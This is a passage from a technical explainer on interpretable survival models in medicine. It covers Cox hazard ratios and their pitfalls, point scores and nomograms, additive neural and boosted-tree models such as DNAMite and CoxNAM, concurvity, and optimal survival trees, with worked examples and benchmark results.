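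Ratios of 1 and 3 fit almost as well as 1.73, so these data provide hardly any evidence about the effect of diabetes. If patient 1 had been the one with diabetes, the likelihood would keep rising as r grew, so no value would fit best. *Comparison of the Cox Proportional Hazards Model and Random Survival Forest Algorithm* (Graf, Todd and Baksh, 2026) cites the rule of thumb that a Cox model needs at least ten events for each variable, and problems like these are one reason for that rule.

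### From a coefficient to a probability

Because the baseline hazard cancels, the coefficients alone cannot show how many people will die by a given date. That requires a second step to estimate the baseline, usually with the Breslow estimator. At each death, this estimator increases the baseline cumulative hazard by 1 divided by the sum of r over everyone at risk. In the example, the total by month 6 is 1/4.73 + 1/2.73, or 0.577. Predicted survival beyond month 6 is exp(−0.577), or 56%, for a patient without diabetes and 0.56^1.73, or 37%, for a patient with diabetes.

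A paper that prints only hazard ratios leaves out this second step. Dumas and Stensrud (2025), in *How hazard ratios can mislead and why it matters in practice*, illustrate the problem with an invented trial of hormone-blocking therapy for breast cancer, in which the hazard ratio is 0.5 for everyone. Among women with no other illness, the therapy raises five-year survival without recurrence from 88.1% to 93.9%, a gain of 5.8 percentage points. Among women with another illness, the same measure rises from 67.7% to 82.6%, a gain of 14.9 points. A woman deciding whether the side effects are worth it needs to know which gain applies to her. *Standardised survival probabilities* also points out that a hazard ratio does not give the size of the absolute effect.

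A hazard ratio also differs from a ratio of risks. In another of Dumas and Stensrud's examples, treatment halves a yearly hazard of 0.05, so the hazard ratio is 0.5, but the five-year risk falls from 22.6% to 11.9%, a ratio of 0.53. The two ratios are close when events are rare and differ more as events accumulate. If doctors followed everyone until death, the ratio of risks would be 1, even if the hazard ratio had been 0.5 throughout.

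### Points and nomograms

A point score turns the formula into a table that a doctor can add up by hand. Georgantas and Richiardi (2026), in *Gradient Boosted Risk Scores*, present one for hospital admission with heart failure, which they derived from UK Biobank, a large British health study. It includes these rows:

| Characteristic | Points |
|---|---|
| Age under 50 | 0 |
| Age 50 to 59 | 0.3 |
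| Age 60 to 69 | 0.9 |
| Age 70 or over | 1.6 |
| Male | 0.4 |
| Smoker | 1.1 |
| Heart's main chamber pumps out less than 50% of its blood per beat | 1.9 |

The points are on the log-hazard scale. A 65-year-old male smoker whose heart pumps normally gets 2.4 points from these rows, so his hazard is exp(2.4), or about 11, times that of a non-smoking woman under 50 who is otherwise similar. The rows are also easy to compare with each other. For example, smoking adds slightly fewer points than being over 70 rather than in one's fifties.

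The table doesn't give baseline survival, so it can't show whether the man's risk is high. His five-year risk is about 1% if 99.9% of people with no points avoid admission for that long, and about 20% if 98% do.

Dividing age into bands discards information. People aged 60 and 69 get the same points, while a person's predicted hazard doubles on their seventieth birthday. Many scores also round points to whole numbers. Suppose one point stands for 0.5 on the log-hazard scale. Smoking (1.1) and being in one's sixties (0.9) then both become two points, although their hazard ratios were 3.0 and 2.5. Rounding errors can also add up. A male smoker in his sixties with a weak heart scores 4.3 in the original table. In the rounded table he gets nine points, which stand for 4.5, so rounding overstates his hazard by 22%.

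A nomogram avoids most of this rounding. It is a printed chart with a ruler for each variable, and variables that can change the hazard more have longer rulers. The doctor reads off the points for the patient's value on each ruler and adds them up. A final ruler converts the total into a probability, such as five-year survival. This ruler incorporates the baseline, so the nomogram gives an absolute risk.

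Georgantas and Richiardi's algorithm builds a score by adding one yes-or-no threshold at a time to improve how the score ranks pairs of patients, rather than starting from a Cox model. It combines repeated thresholds into a single row. On four diseases in UK Biobank, the scores had about the same C-index as an ordinary Cox model for heart failure and chronic lung disease, and a slightly lower one for diabetes (0.698 against 0.713) and kidney disease (0.674 against 0.698). These gaps are smaller than the typical variation between random splits of the data.

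These survival scores were tested only with the C-index, however, which would stay the same if every point value doubled, even though the smoker's hazard ratio would rise from 3 to 9. Readers should therefore check a score's calibration before interpreting its points as hazard ratios.

### Choosing a few variables

A hospital may record hundreds of variables, but a score that doctors add up by hand can use only a few. A common way to choose them is the lasso, which selects the coefficients that maximise

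log partial likelihood − λ(|b₁| + |b₂| + … + |bₚ|).

In a lasso model, a coefficient stays at exactly zero unless moving it away from zero improves the fit by more than it adds to the penalty. A larger penalty weight, λ, leaves fewer variables in the model. The penalty also shrinks the remaining coefficients, so their hazard ratios tend to be too close to 1.

The analyst can instead limit the number of variables directly. This avoids this shrinkage but is much harder to compute, because there are, for example, about 17 trillion ways to choose 10 variables from 100. The FastSurvival method of Liu, Zhang and Rudin uses a shortcut called beam search. It adds one variable at a time, choosing those that would improve the fit most, and refits all the coefficients after each addition. At each step it keeps several promising sets instead of only the best. This usually finds a good set but doesn't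 prove that no better one exists.

Beam search requires a huge number of small fits, and the standard fitting algorithms are not reliable enough for it. They approximate the error curve with a parabola and jump to its lowest point. Where the curve is nearly flat, that point can be far beyond the true minimum. Liu and colleagues show cases in which this makes the error increase sharply. They noticed that, for each death, the curvature in one coefficient equals a weighted variance of the corresponding variable among the people at risk. A variance can't exceed a quarter of the squared range, so a yes-or-no variable contributes at most 1/4 per death. This limit lets their algorithm use a parabola that never falls below the true curve, so every step reduces the error.

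Liu and colleagues tested the method on artificial data in which 15 highly correlated variables affected the hazard. With 1,200 people, it was the only method to identify all 15. With fewer people, every method made more mistakes. On real data about employees leaving their jobs, it also predicted better than other sparse Cox methods with the same number of variables. The artificial data came from a Cox model, though, and the researchers acknowledge that the model's assumptions do not always hold.

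Other algorithms search for whole-number points directly, without rounding. *Learning an Interpretable Risk Scoring System for Maximizing Decision Net Benefit* (2026) describes one of them, RiskSLIM, which uses mixed-integer optimisation to find a few small whole-number weights. RiskSLIM predicts yes-or-no outcomes. According to a comparison in *SHAPoint* (2025), neither RiskSLIM nor its faster relative FasterRisk handles survival data, while SHAPoint and a version of AutoScore do. An analyst who wants to use RiskSLIM to predict death within five years must first decide how to treat patients who left the study in year two.

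### Variables that overlap

A coefficient's size depends on the variable's unit of measurement, so the largest coefficient doesn't necessarily belong to the most important variable, though readers often assume it does. If age has a coefficient of 0.04 per year and smoking has one of 0.7, a 20-year difference in age contributes 0.8, which is more than smoking contributes. Langbein and colleagues advise comparing coefficients multiplied by the patient's values, or standardising the variables first.

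Correlation between variables is a more serious problem. A coefficient describes how the hazard changes when one variable changes and the others stay the same, but closely related variables rarely change separately. In one of Langbein and colleagues' simulations, two nearly identical variables had true coefficients of −4.5 and +4.5. Read alone, the second appears to multiply the hazard by 90 for each unit. But increasing both variables by one unit leaves the hazard unchanged, because the two effects cancel.

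The opposite effects in that simulation were real, but in actual data they can appear only because of how the model happened to fit. If two blood tests measure almost the same thing, the data determine the sum of their coefficients quite well but not how to divide it between them. Coefficients of 0.3 and 0.3 predict nearly the same risks as 0.6 and 0, or as 2.6 and −2.0, though the last pair would suggest that higher values on the second test indicate lower risk. The lasso often keeps one such variable and drops the other, so a variable's absence from a short score doesn't show that it is unrelated to the disease.

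### Hazard ratios and causes

A doctor who sees 1.1 points for smoking can't conclude that quitting would cut a patient's hazard to a third, because smokers differ from non-smokers in other ways. Georgantas and Richiardi expect that the points would fall if the score included physical activity and social factors. They describe the points as contributions to the score, not as causal effects.

A randomised trial removes such differences at the start, but they can return as people die. In the invented trial in which therapy has a hazard ratio of 0.5 for everyone, half the women in each group have another illness that triples their hazard. These women die or relapse sooner, especially without treatment. After four years, they make up 44.8% of the untreated women still in the comparison and 47.4% of the treated ones. Because the treated group is then slightly frailer, the hazard ratio for all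 women together rises from 0.50 in the first year to 0.51 in the fifth, although treatment still halves each woman's hazard. *The built-in selection bias of hazard ratios formalized using structural causal models* describes this process as a gradual loss of randomisation among the survivors.

Adding a variable to a Cox model can change another variable's hazard ratio even if the two were unrelated at the start of follow-up. Dumas and Stensrud point out that hazard ratios from a trial and an observational study are therefore not comparable if only the observational one is adjusted for other variables. They recommend reporting differences in survival at fixed times, which don't have this problem.

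Researchers disagree about how large the distortion is in practice. *The Hazards of Hazard Ratios* (Hernán, 2010) drew attention to it with a trial of hormone therapy after menopause. The hazard ratio for heart disease fell from 1.81 in the first year to about 0.70 after six years. Hernán argued that it fell because the most susceptible women on hormones had already developed heart disease, so the later ratio need not mean that the therapy eventually protects women.

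Abrahamowicz, Beauchamp and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the hazards of hazard ratios through simulations and case studies*, tested whether a hidden risk factor could explain the hazard ratios in a trial of hormone therapy, which were 1.24 overall and 0.70 late in follow-up. They simulated trials of the same size, with a true hazard ratio of 1.81 throughout and a hidden factor that multiplied the hazard by 25. Only one of 6,000 simulated trials gave an overall ratio as low as 1.24, and none gave a late ratio as low as 0.70. The researchers suggest other causes, including that 42% of the women assigned to hormones stopped taking them. The late ratio was also uncertain (95% confidence interval 0.42 to 1.14).

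Their wider simulations suggest that the bias is usually small when few people have the event, as in most studies of heart disease, but can be large when most people do. When a common hidden factor multiplied the hazard by ten and about 80% of patients had the event, the estimated log hazard ratio was 40% too small. Hernán's warning is therefore more relevant to a study of advanced cancer, where most patients die during follow-up, than to his own example.

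### A treatment that helps and then harms

So far the individual hazard ratios have been constant, as the Cox model assumes. In the simulation of 3,000 patients mentioned in the opening section, Langbein and colleagues made the treatment's effect change over time. The preprint gives the treatment's log-hazard ratio as −2.5 + 5t. At time 0, the hazard with treatment is 8% of the hazard without it. At time 0.5 treatment has no effect, and at time 1 it multiplies the hazard by 12.

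A random survival forest and a Cox model were each used to predict survival for held-out patients with and without treatment. The forest's average curves crossed, as they should, but the Cox model's could not. The two models had similar Brier scores, so a researcher who compared only these scores would not have noticed that the Cox model misrepresented the treatment's effect.

The Cox coefficient in this example faithfully explains the Cox model, because the model uses exactly that number for every patient at every time. A doctor who relied on it would understand the model but draw the wrong conclusion about the treatment.

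Analysts can check for this kind of error with a standard test by Grambsch and Therneau, which compares the characteristics of each patient who dies with the weighted average among everyone at risk at that time. If a hazard ratio is constant, the differences should show no trend over time. Graf and colleagues applied the test to Cox models of two trials, with 312 liver patients and 474 prostate cancer patients, and rejected proportional hazards in both (p = 0.008 and p = 0.036). The test can miss a change in the hazard ratio when there are few events, and it does not show whether a treatment is wearing off, patients are abandoning it or the frailest have died.

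Once analysts know that an effect changes, they can add a term to the Cox model:

log-hazard ratio for treatment at time t = b₁ + b₂t.

This has exactly the right form for the simulated treatment, with b₁ = −2.5 and b₂ = 5, and a reader can still calculate the hazard ratio for any time. But the analyst has to choose how the effect changes over time, whereas the forest's predictions showed the reversal without anyone specifying it. A straight line can also give absurd values at later times, such as a hazard ratio of about 1,800 at time 2. Flexible curves fit better but are harder to summarise in a table of points. Predicting survival also takes more work, because the analyst must add up the changing hazard over time instead of raising the baseline survival to a fixed power.

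The extra work can be worthwhile for the patient. Abrahamowicz and colleagues cite a study of more than 40,000 dialysis patients on a kidney waiting list. In the first weeks after a transplant, recipients' hazard of death was 2.8 times that of similar patients still waiting, but after a year it was 0.3 times that of the patients still waiting. A single hazard ratio would show neither the danger of the operation nor the size of the later benefit.

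## Additive survival models with one risk curve for each variable

In a Cox model, every extra unit of a variable changes the log-hazard by the same amount. The step from age 40 to 41 counts as much as the step from 80 to 81, and if low body weight raises the hazard, high body weight must lower it. Analysts can work around this by dividing a variable into bands or adding a squared term, but then they have to guess the shape in advance. An additive model estimates the shape from the data. It keeps the sum in the Cox formula and replaces each weighted variable with a curve:

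log h(t | x) = log h₀(t) + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₚ(xₚ).

The Cox model is the special case in which every risk curve is a straight line. Each curve depends on only one variable, so an analyst can plot it, and the plots and the baseline hazard together make up the whole model.

### Reading a prediction from the plots

Suppose a model predicts death from four variables. For each variable, the reader finds the patient's value on the horizontal axis and notes the height of the curve there.

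| Variable | Patient's value | Height of the curve |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 68 | +0.7 |
| Body mass index | 19 | +0.3 |
| Systolic blood pressure | 150 | +0.2 |
| Smoking | No | −0.2 |
| Total | | +1.0 |

The patient's total is 1.0, so her hazard is exp(1.0), or 2.72, times the baseline. If baseline survival at five years is 0.95, hers is 0.95^2.72, or 0.87. Suppose the curve for body mass index is U-shaped, falling to −0.1 at 25 and rising to +0.3 at 33, her current index. With an index of 25, her total would be 0.6 and her survival 0.91. A Cox model would have to fit a straight line to the U, and might estimate almost no effect of weight.

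Only differences in height along a curve are meaningful. Adding 1 to the whole age curve and subtracting 1 from the whole blood pressure curve would leave every prediction unchanged. Software can remove this ambiguity by shifting each curve so that its average over the training patients is zero. The curve's average distance from zero is then a measure of the variable's importance.

Some additive models also include terms for chosen pairs of variables, which a reader looks up on a coloured grid. If a variable appears in a pair, its own curve no longer shows its whole effect. Van Ness and Udell (2025), in *dnamite*, describe two ways to limit the confusion. The software can fit the single curves first and freeze them before it adds any pairs, or it can fit the curves and pairs together and then move any part of a pair's effect that one variable can explain back into that variable's curve.

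### Splines, boosted trees and small neural networks

A spline joins short polynomial pieces into a smooth curve, with a penalty that discourages wiggles. Established packages in the statistical language R fit splines to survival data, but Van Ness and Udell note that these packages support only proportional hazards.

Boosted trees produce stepped risk curves instead of smooth ones. The algorithm starts with flat curves and repeatedly adds a very small tree that uses one variable and corrects part of the remaining error. A stepped curve can follow a sudden jump that a spline would smooth over. The best-known package of this kind, InterpretML, doesn't handle survival data. *Interpretable Survival Analysis for Heart Failure Risk Prediction* (2023) therefore uses survival stacking to turn the task into yes-or-no prediction. At each time when someone has the event, the analyst writes one row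 for every person still at risk and marks who had the event. The four surgical patients in the opening example would produce four rows for month 2 and two for month 6. With hundreds of thousands of patients, the table becomes very large.

A neural additive model gives each variable its own small neural network and trains all the networks together. Nobody can follow the arithmetic inside such a network, but this isn't necessary because the network has only one input variable, and a plot shows its output for every value of that variable. A network can output several numbers at once, which makes it easy to learn a separate curve for each prediction time. Most of the newer survival models use neural networks for this reason.

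### The asthma curve

In 2015, Rich Caruana and colleagues published a pneumonia study that used an additive model built from boosted trees, with terms for some pairs of variables. The model predicted a yes-or-no outcome, whether a patient would die, so the heights of its curves were added on the scale of log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of death divided by the chance of survival. The term for asthma was below zero, so asthma lowered the predicted risk. Patients with asthma had done well because hospitals treated them more intensively, as discussed under Rudin's argument.

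In an earlier project on the same patients, a neural network had predicted best, but a separate rule-learning method had already learned a rule that asthma lowered risk. The researchers decided not to use the network on patients because, although they could have corrected for asthma, they couldn't tell which other patterns of this kind it had learned. With an additive model, doctors can inspect every curve, and an analyst can raise the asthma term by hand without changing the others.

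Such a repair corrects the direction of the effect but not its size, because the records contain few asthma patients who went without the extra care. Deleting the asthma column and retraining could be worse, because the model might then assign part of asthma's effect to correlated variables such as wheezing, where a doctor would be less likely to notice it.

### Additive curves for survival times

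CoxNAM, which Liangchen Xu and Chonghui Guo proposed in 2023, applies the neural version directly to the Cox model. The heights add on the log-hazard scale, and hazard ratios stay constant over time. (The similarly named SurvNAM fits such curves to the predictions of a black box.)

*CoxSE* (Alabdallah, Hamed and colleagues, 2024) compared CoxNAM with an ordinary Cox model and with DeepSurv, a black box that replaces the weighted sum with one neural network. One test used 50,000 simulated people whose log-hazard was 3x₁² + 2x₂² + x₃², so that high and low values were equally dangerous. The Cox model had a C-index of 0.50, no better than chance, while CoxNAM and DeepSurv both reached 0.75. An analyst who suspected this shape could have fixed the Cox model by adding squared terms. On data from 458,117 American cancer patients, the Cox model scored 0.801, CoxNAM 0.839 and DeepSurv 0.844, so using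 only a separate curve for each variable achieved almost nine-tenths of DeepSurv's improvement over the Cox model. On FLCHAIN, a study of 7,874 people that tested whether a blood protein predicts death, all three models scored between 0.783 and 0.786.

DyS, the model in Van Ness and Udell's *Interpretable Prediction and Feature Selection for Survival Analysis* (2024), allows hazard ratios to change over time. It divides the follow-up period into intervals and learns a separate curve for each variable in each interval. It then adds the heights of the curves within each interval and converts the totals into probabilities that sum to 1. In Van Ness and Udell's heart failure data, the curve for body temperature slopes upwards at one year and downwards at three. They suggest that a high temperature may signal immediate risk, while a low one may accompany a condition that causes heart failure later.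 A model with constant hazard ratios could show only one of these slopes.

However, the curves from DyS are awkward to interpret. Patients usually want to know the chance of an event by a given time, such as three years, but the curves describe the chance of an event in the interval around that time. Converting the totals to probabilities also means that a higher total in one interval lowers the probability in all the others.

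Its successor, DNAMite, uses a different scale. Van Ness, Block and Udell (2024), in *DNAMite*, model the log-odds that the event has happened by time t:

log [P(event by t) / P(no event by t)] = b(t) + f₁(x₁, t) + … + fₚ(xₚ, t),

plus terms for some pairs. If b(t) is −2 at five years and a patient's heights add up to +1, her log-odds are −1 and her five-year risk is 27%. For a patient whose heights add up to zero, it is 12%. The training procedure minimises essentially the Brier score with weights for censoring. Nothing in the formula itself prevents the predicted five-year risk from being lower than the three-year risk.

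Van Ness and colleagues argue that this scale is easier for doctors to interpret than CoxNAM's, which they say has no simple clinical meaning. That seems overstated, since doctors regularly see hazard ratios. Log-odds are not probabilities either. Adding 1 to the log-odds raises a 5% risk to 12.5% but a 50% risk to 73%. The more important gain is that the effects can change over time.

The models were tested on five datasets using the time-dependent AUC. At a given time, this is the share of pairs in which the model gives a higher risk to someone who has had the event than to someone who hasn't. The table shows averages over several times and five random splits of the data.

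| Dataset | Cox | CoxNAM | DyS | DNAMite | Best of four black boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLCHAIN | 0.954 | 0.928 | 0.957 | 0.950 | 0.955 |
| METABRIC (breast cancer) | 0.707 | 0.729 | 0.730 | 0.756 | 0.730 |
| SUPPORT (seriously ill hospital patients) | 0.815 | 0.819 | 0.838 | 0.834 | 0.835 |
| UNOS (organ transplants) | 0.692 | 0.752 | 0.724 | 0.779 | 0.769 |
| Heart failure | 0.827 | 0.779 | 0.829 | 0.841 | 0.843 |

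DNAMite scored higher than every black-box model on two datasets and within 0.005 of the best one on the other three. Comparing it with the best of four black-box models on each dataset favours the black boxes. However, DNAMite's developers ran all the models themselves, which may favour DNAMite, and a random survival forest was too slow to finish on the two largest datasets. CoxNAM scored low on heart failure, but its standard deviation between splits was 0.134, so at least one of its runs probably failed.

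### Separate curves for competing events

A patient waiting for a liver transplant may die or receive one, and whichever happens first rules out the other. For such competing events, CRISP-NAM (Ramachandram and Raval, 2025) learns a separate curve for each variable and each event. The model adds the heights of an event's curves on the scale of the logarithm of its cause-specific hazard, which is the momentary rate of that event among people who have had neither.

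The curves can show that a variable raises one hazard and lowers another, but the probability of either event depends on both sets of curves. Suppose a man's hazard of heart disease is 0.02 per year and his hazard of death from other causes is 0.03. His ten-year risk of heart disease is 15.7%. If a second illness doubles the other hazard to 0.06, his risk of heart disease falls to 13.8%, although the heights read from the heart disease plots do not change.

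Ramachandram and Raval compared CRISP-NAM with two black boxes, DeepHit and Neural Fine-Gray. On 4,434 people from the Framingham Heart Study, its AUC for cardiovascular disease at the median event time was 0.832, against 0.831 for DeepHit and 0.673 for Neural Fine-Gray. Its probabilities were much worse than DeepHit's, with a Brier score of 0.320 against 0.101 at the same time. Predicting 50% for everybody would have scored 0.25. CRISP-NAM's Brier score also varied widely between splits. Ramachandram and Raval suspect that the poor probabilities come from the training objective, which rewards ranking, and the extra weight they gave to rare events. On simulated data the ranking was poor as well, with an AUC of 0.660 against 0.833.

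A version of the asthma problem also appears in the Framingham curves. According to the plots, people who already had coronary heart disease or angina were less likely to develop cardiovascular disease. Ramachandram and Raval reject this as a real effect. They suggest that smoothing may have distorted the estimates because few participants had these conditions. They also note that the study had excluded most people with severe heart disease, so those who remained were unusually healthy or already under treatment. In the SUPPORT2 data on seriously ill patients, the model likewise associated being Black with a lower risk of death from cancer, which contradicts established epidemiology. The plots made both problems visible but could not show which explanation was right.

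### Weights that depend on the patient

In the models described so far, a given blood pressure contributes the same amount for every patient unless a pair term changes it. Three other designs drop this constraint to gain flexibility.

ADHAM, from Ketenci, Jeanselme and colleagues (2025), in *ADHAM*, adds hazards instead of log-hazards:

h(t | x) = w₁(x) h₁(t | x₁) + … + wₚ(x) hₚ(t | xₚ).

Each hⱼ is the hazard the model would predict from one variable alone, and the weights sum to 1. A neural network assigns the patient to a mixture of subgroups, each with its own weights. In the SUPPORT data, one subgroup consists of patients with low heart and breathing rates, and its weights emphasise those two variables. A doctor can read the hazard curves and the table of subgroup weights, but not the network that assigns patients to subgroups.

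The formula is a weighted average, so a patient's predicted hazard can't exceed the highest of her single-variable hazards. Risk factors therefore can't multiply each other's effects as they do in a Cox model.

The model still ranked patients nearly as well as the best black box. At the median event time, its C-index on SUPPORT was 0.630, against 0.631 for the best black box, 0.612 for TimeNAM (an additive model with time-varying curves) and 0.567 for the Cox model. On patients with chronic kidney disease it scored 0.618, against 0.630 for the best black box, and on FLCHAIN 0.795 against 0.800. Its Brier score on SUPPORT was 0.222, no better than the Cox model's and slightly worse than the best black box's 0.211. When Ketenci and colleagues merged similar subgroups after training, reducing 100 to between 11 and 19, the C-index on SUPPORT fell by only 0.001.

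CoxSE stays on the log-hazard scale but computes a new set of Cox weights for each patient:

log h(t | x) = log h₀(t) + w₁(x)x₁ + … + wₚ(x)xₚ.

CoxSE's neural network computes the weights from all the variables together. Almost any function can be written as this Cox-like sum, for instance by putting the entire prediction into w₁. The weights are therefore informative only because training penalises differences between them and the model's local slopes (how much the log-hazard changes when one variable changes slightly). To the extent that the penalty has worked, a doctor can read w₁(x) as a coefficient that holds for patients very similar to this one. Alabdallah and colleagues found that CoxSE ranked patients as well as DeepSurv, with a C-index of 0.844 on the cancer records. In their hybrid, CoxSENAM, each weight depends only on its own variable, so the model is additive, with one curve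 per variable. It scored the same as CoxNAM on those records.

The odds-based model ODDS-DR, from November 2026, goes furthest from readable curves. Versnjak, Welte and colleagues (2026), in *Odds-Structured Distributional Regression for Interpretable Time-to-Event Prediction*, write the log-odds of an event by time t as

z₁(x) + z₂(x) × (log t − log t₀),

where t₀ is a reference time. If t₀ is one year, z₁ is −1 and z₂ is 0.8, the risk is 27% at one year and 47% at three. The two terms add exactly, and they separate a patient's risk at the reference time from how fast it grows. But z₁ and z₂ are both outputs of a neural network that uses all the variables, so there is no curve for age or blood pressure. To divide the outputs among the variables, the team uses layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the prediction backwards through the network and shares it out at each layer. This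 is a post-hoc explanation, though the additive form makes it cheap, since two backward passes cover all prediction times.

On SUPPORT2, ODDS-DR had a C-index of 0.83, against 0.81 for CoxNAM and 0.80 for the Cox model. On 160 patients with a narrowed aorta, ODDS-DR scored 0.64 and the Cox model 0.68, but the intervals were too wide to separate them. Versnjak and colleagues also checked whether the explanations gave high importance to the variables named in clinical guidelines and earlier studies. On SUPPORT2 this agreement, measured as an AUC, was 0.89 for ODDS-DR, 0.78 for the Cox coefficients and 0.76 for CoxNAM. Such agreement is reassuring, but it doesn't show that an explanation is faithful to the model, because a faithful explanation of a model that relied on something absurd would disagree with the guidelines.

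### Different curves with the same predictions

When variables overlap, their effects are hard to separate in an additive model, just as they are in a Cox model. Curves make the problem worse because they can match each other in more ways than linear terms can. Concurvity occurs when a sum of curves for some variables can exactly or nearly reproduce the curve for another. It is then impossible to tell from the data which variable the effect belongs to.

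The Glasgow Coma Scale, which doctors use to assess consciousness, gives an exact example. Its total is the sum of separate scores for eye, verbal and motor responses, and the intensive-care dataset that Van Ness and Udell use to demonstrate their software contains all four numbers. Suppose an analyst adds 0.1 per point to the slope of the total's curve and subtracts 0.1 per point from the slope of each part's curve. For any patient with complete scores, the changes cancel and the prediction stays the same. Yet a doctor reading the altered plots might conclude that a higher total, which indicates a more alert patient, is dangerous.

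Even without overlapping variables, good predictions don't guarantee accurate curves. Van Ness and colleagues simulated data with known curves and trained DNAMite with and without a step that blends neighbouring values. Without this step, the curves were much more jagged and further from the truth, but the predictions were about as accurate. They advise choosing the amount of smoothing by how smooth the curves should look. Some of the detail in a plot therefore reflects the analyst's taste, so doctors shouldn't give much weight to a small bump.

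Alabdallah and colleagues found a related problem in simulated data where three variables had linear effects of 0.44, 0.66 and 0.88. CoxNAM predicted as well as the other models but ranked the variables in the wrong order of importance. The researchers conclude that an additive form doesn't guarantee a valid explanation. A vertical shift of the curves is one possible cause of the wrong ranking, because it changes their average distance from zero without changing any prediction.

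The explanations also differed in stability, meaning how much an explanation changes from one patient to a very similar one. The Cox model was the most stable, since it uses the same weights for everyone. CoxSE and the hybrid came next, ahead of both CoxNAM and DeepSurv explained with SHAP values. Part of this advantage may arise because the comparison used different quantities. CoxSE's explanations are weights, whereas CoxNAM's are heights on a curve, which change wherever the curve slopes. Stability also does not imply accuracy, since the Cox model was perfectly stable on data where it predicted no better than chance.

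The most common remedy for concurvity is to use fewer variables. DyS and DNAMite multiply each curve by a gate between 0 and 1, and a penalty pushes the gates of less useful variables to exactly zero. This removes much of the overlap, but like the lasso it can drop one of two equivalent blood tests more or less by chance. DNAMite also trains several models on different parts of the data and draws a band around each curve to show how far they differ. A wide band is a useful warning that the curve may be unreliable, but a narrow band is weaker evidence that it is reliable, because the same training procedure may divide a shared effect in the same arbitrary way every time.

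ADHAM trains each hazard curve using only its own variable, so the other variables can't distort it. Ketenci and colleagues report that the curves are then stable from one training run to the next. Each curve shows how risk varies with a measurement, which doctors may find useful, but not what the measurement adds to the rest of the record. For example, a curve for grey hair would rise steeply because people with grey hair are older, whereas a model that also included age could show that hair colour adds nothing. Doctors who want to know what a measurement adds need the usual curves, which are trained on all the variables together and are less stable.

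### Interactions and too many plots

A sum of single curves can't represent an effect that depends on another variable. Alabdallah and colleagues added the term 3x₁x₂ to their simulated log-hazard. As x₁ increases, this term raises the hazard when x₂ is positive and lowers it when x₂ is negative. The two effects cancel on average, so the curve for x₁ doesn't show them. DeepSurv and CoxSE both had a C-index of 0.779, while the additive model CoxNAM had 0.708. In further simulations, the additive models fell further behind as the interaction grew stronger. The gap on the real cancer records was only 0.005, so interactions of this strength may be uncommon in such data.

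Pair terms can capture these effects, but 1,000 variables form about 500,000 pairs. DyS first selects single variables, then considers only pairs among those it kept, so it could miss a pair whose variables have no effect on their own.

*Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) proposes giving a variable several curves, with simple conditions that determine which one applies. In a model of bicycle rentals, the hour of the day has one curve for working days, with peaks at the morning and evening commute, and another for days off, with a single broad peak around midday. A prediction is still the sum of one curve height per variable. On this dataset, the method closed 83% of the accuracy gap between an ordinary additive model and one that also includes pairs of variables. It did no worse than an ordinary additive model on any of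 24 datasets. In a test with 25 participants, people answered questions more accurately from its plots than from the coloured grids used to show the effects of pairs. These tests all used numerical or yes-or-no outcomes. A survival version would also have to handle effects that change over time.

Each of these extensions adds to what a doctor has to read. A model with 50 variables and separate curves for five prediction times has 250 curves, not counting plots for pairs of variables. CRISP-NAM needs 84 curves for the 42 variables and two events in SUPPORT2. Few doctors would check that many plots, and an error like the one about asthma could easily go unnoticed.

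Van Ness and Udell measured how well DyS performs with fewer variables, using heart failure data on about 670,000 patients and 2,410 variables. DyS kept between 45 and 65 variables and had a mean AUC of 0.826, against 0.829 for DeepHit with all 2,410. When they limited DyS to ten variables, its AUC fell to 0.799. The best black-box model scored 0.798 with ten variables, but those ten were selected using a Cox model, so it might have done better with variables selected specifically for it.

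## Survival trees, short formulas and concept-based models

A survival tree, the building block of a random survival forest, replaces the curves of an additive model with yes-or-no questions, such as whether the patient is over 65. Each answer determines the next question. A patient's answers lead to a leaf, which contains the training patients with the same answers, and their Kaplan–Meier curve is her predicted survival function. A tree with three levels of questions has at most eight leaves, so a doctor can print it on one page and trace any prediction by answering at most three questions.

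Each survival curve depends only on the patients in its own leaf, so hazard ratios between leaves don't have to stay constant over time. If a tree splits patients by a treatment that helps at first and harms later, the two curves can cross. Trees also handle interactions without extra terms, because a tree can split on blood pressure among older patients and not among younger ones. But everyone in a leaf gets the same prediction, so a tree can only approximate a steady rise in risk with age as a series of steps, and each step requires another split.

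### Greedy trees and optimal trees

Most survival-tree software is greedy. It chooses the best first question for splitting the data, then repeats the process within each resulting group. This is fast, but the software never revises an early choice.

Suppose two drugs each work well alone but have no benefit together. Of 400 patients, 100 take neither drug, 100 take only A, 100 take only B and 100 take both. Five-year survival is 90% with exactly one drug and 50% otherwise. Splitting on drug A first gives two groups that both have 70% survival, and so does splitting on drug B. A greedy algorithm will therefore choose any other variable that happens to show a small difference, even though a tree that splits on both drugs would separate the patients with 90% survival from those with 50%.

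*Evolving Features vs Evolving Entire Trees with GP for Interpretable Survival Analysis* (Schlender, Bosman and Alderliesten, 2026) simulates a harder version of this problem, in which survival depends on whether exactly one of two conditions holds. The true tree had an integrated Brier score of 0.074. A greedy tree given the original two variables scored 0.106. When it was also given the two correct yes-or-no questions, it still often chose a worse first split and averaged 0.083. It recovered the true tree reliably only when those two questions were its only options.

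The alternative is to search for the best tree as a whole. A full tree with three levels contains seven questions, so choosing each from 100 possible questions gives 100⁷, or 100 trillion, combinations. Two teams published algorithms in 2024 that make this search practical.

Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Sparse Survival Trees*, look for the tree that minimises

integrated Brier score + λ × number of leaves.

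If λ is 0.01, an extra leaf is worth having only if it lowers the Brier score by more than 0.01. An analyst can also limit the tree's depth.

The search is feasible because the score is a sum over leaves. Once the first question has divided the patients into two groups, the best tree for one group doesn't depend on the tree for the other, so the algorithm can solve them separately. In the example with 100 questions, this reduces the work from 100 trillion combinations to about four million. The C-index doesn't allow this shortcut, because it compares patients in different leaves. The algorithm also stores its results, so it needs to find the best tree for each group only once. For example, the group of older smokers is the same whether the question about age comes before or after the one about smoking.

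The algorithm then skips trees that can't score lower than the best one found so far. Suppose that best tree has a total score of 0.20 and the penalty per leaf, λ, is 0.01. A partly built tree has three leaves, and the leaves it has already finalised contribute 0.17 to the Brier score. Any further split would bring the number of leaves to at least four, for a total of at least 0.17 + 0.04 = 0.21, so the algorithm can ignore every extension of this tree. This lower bound rises when some patients have identical answers to every available question but die at different times, because no tree can separate them and some error is unavoidable.

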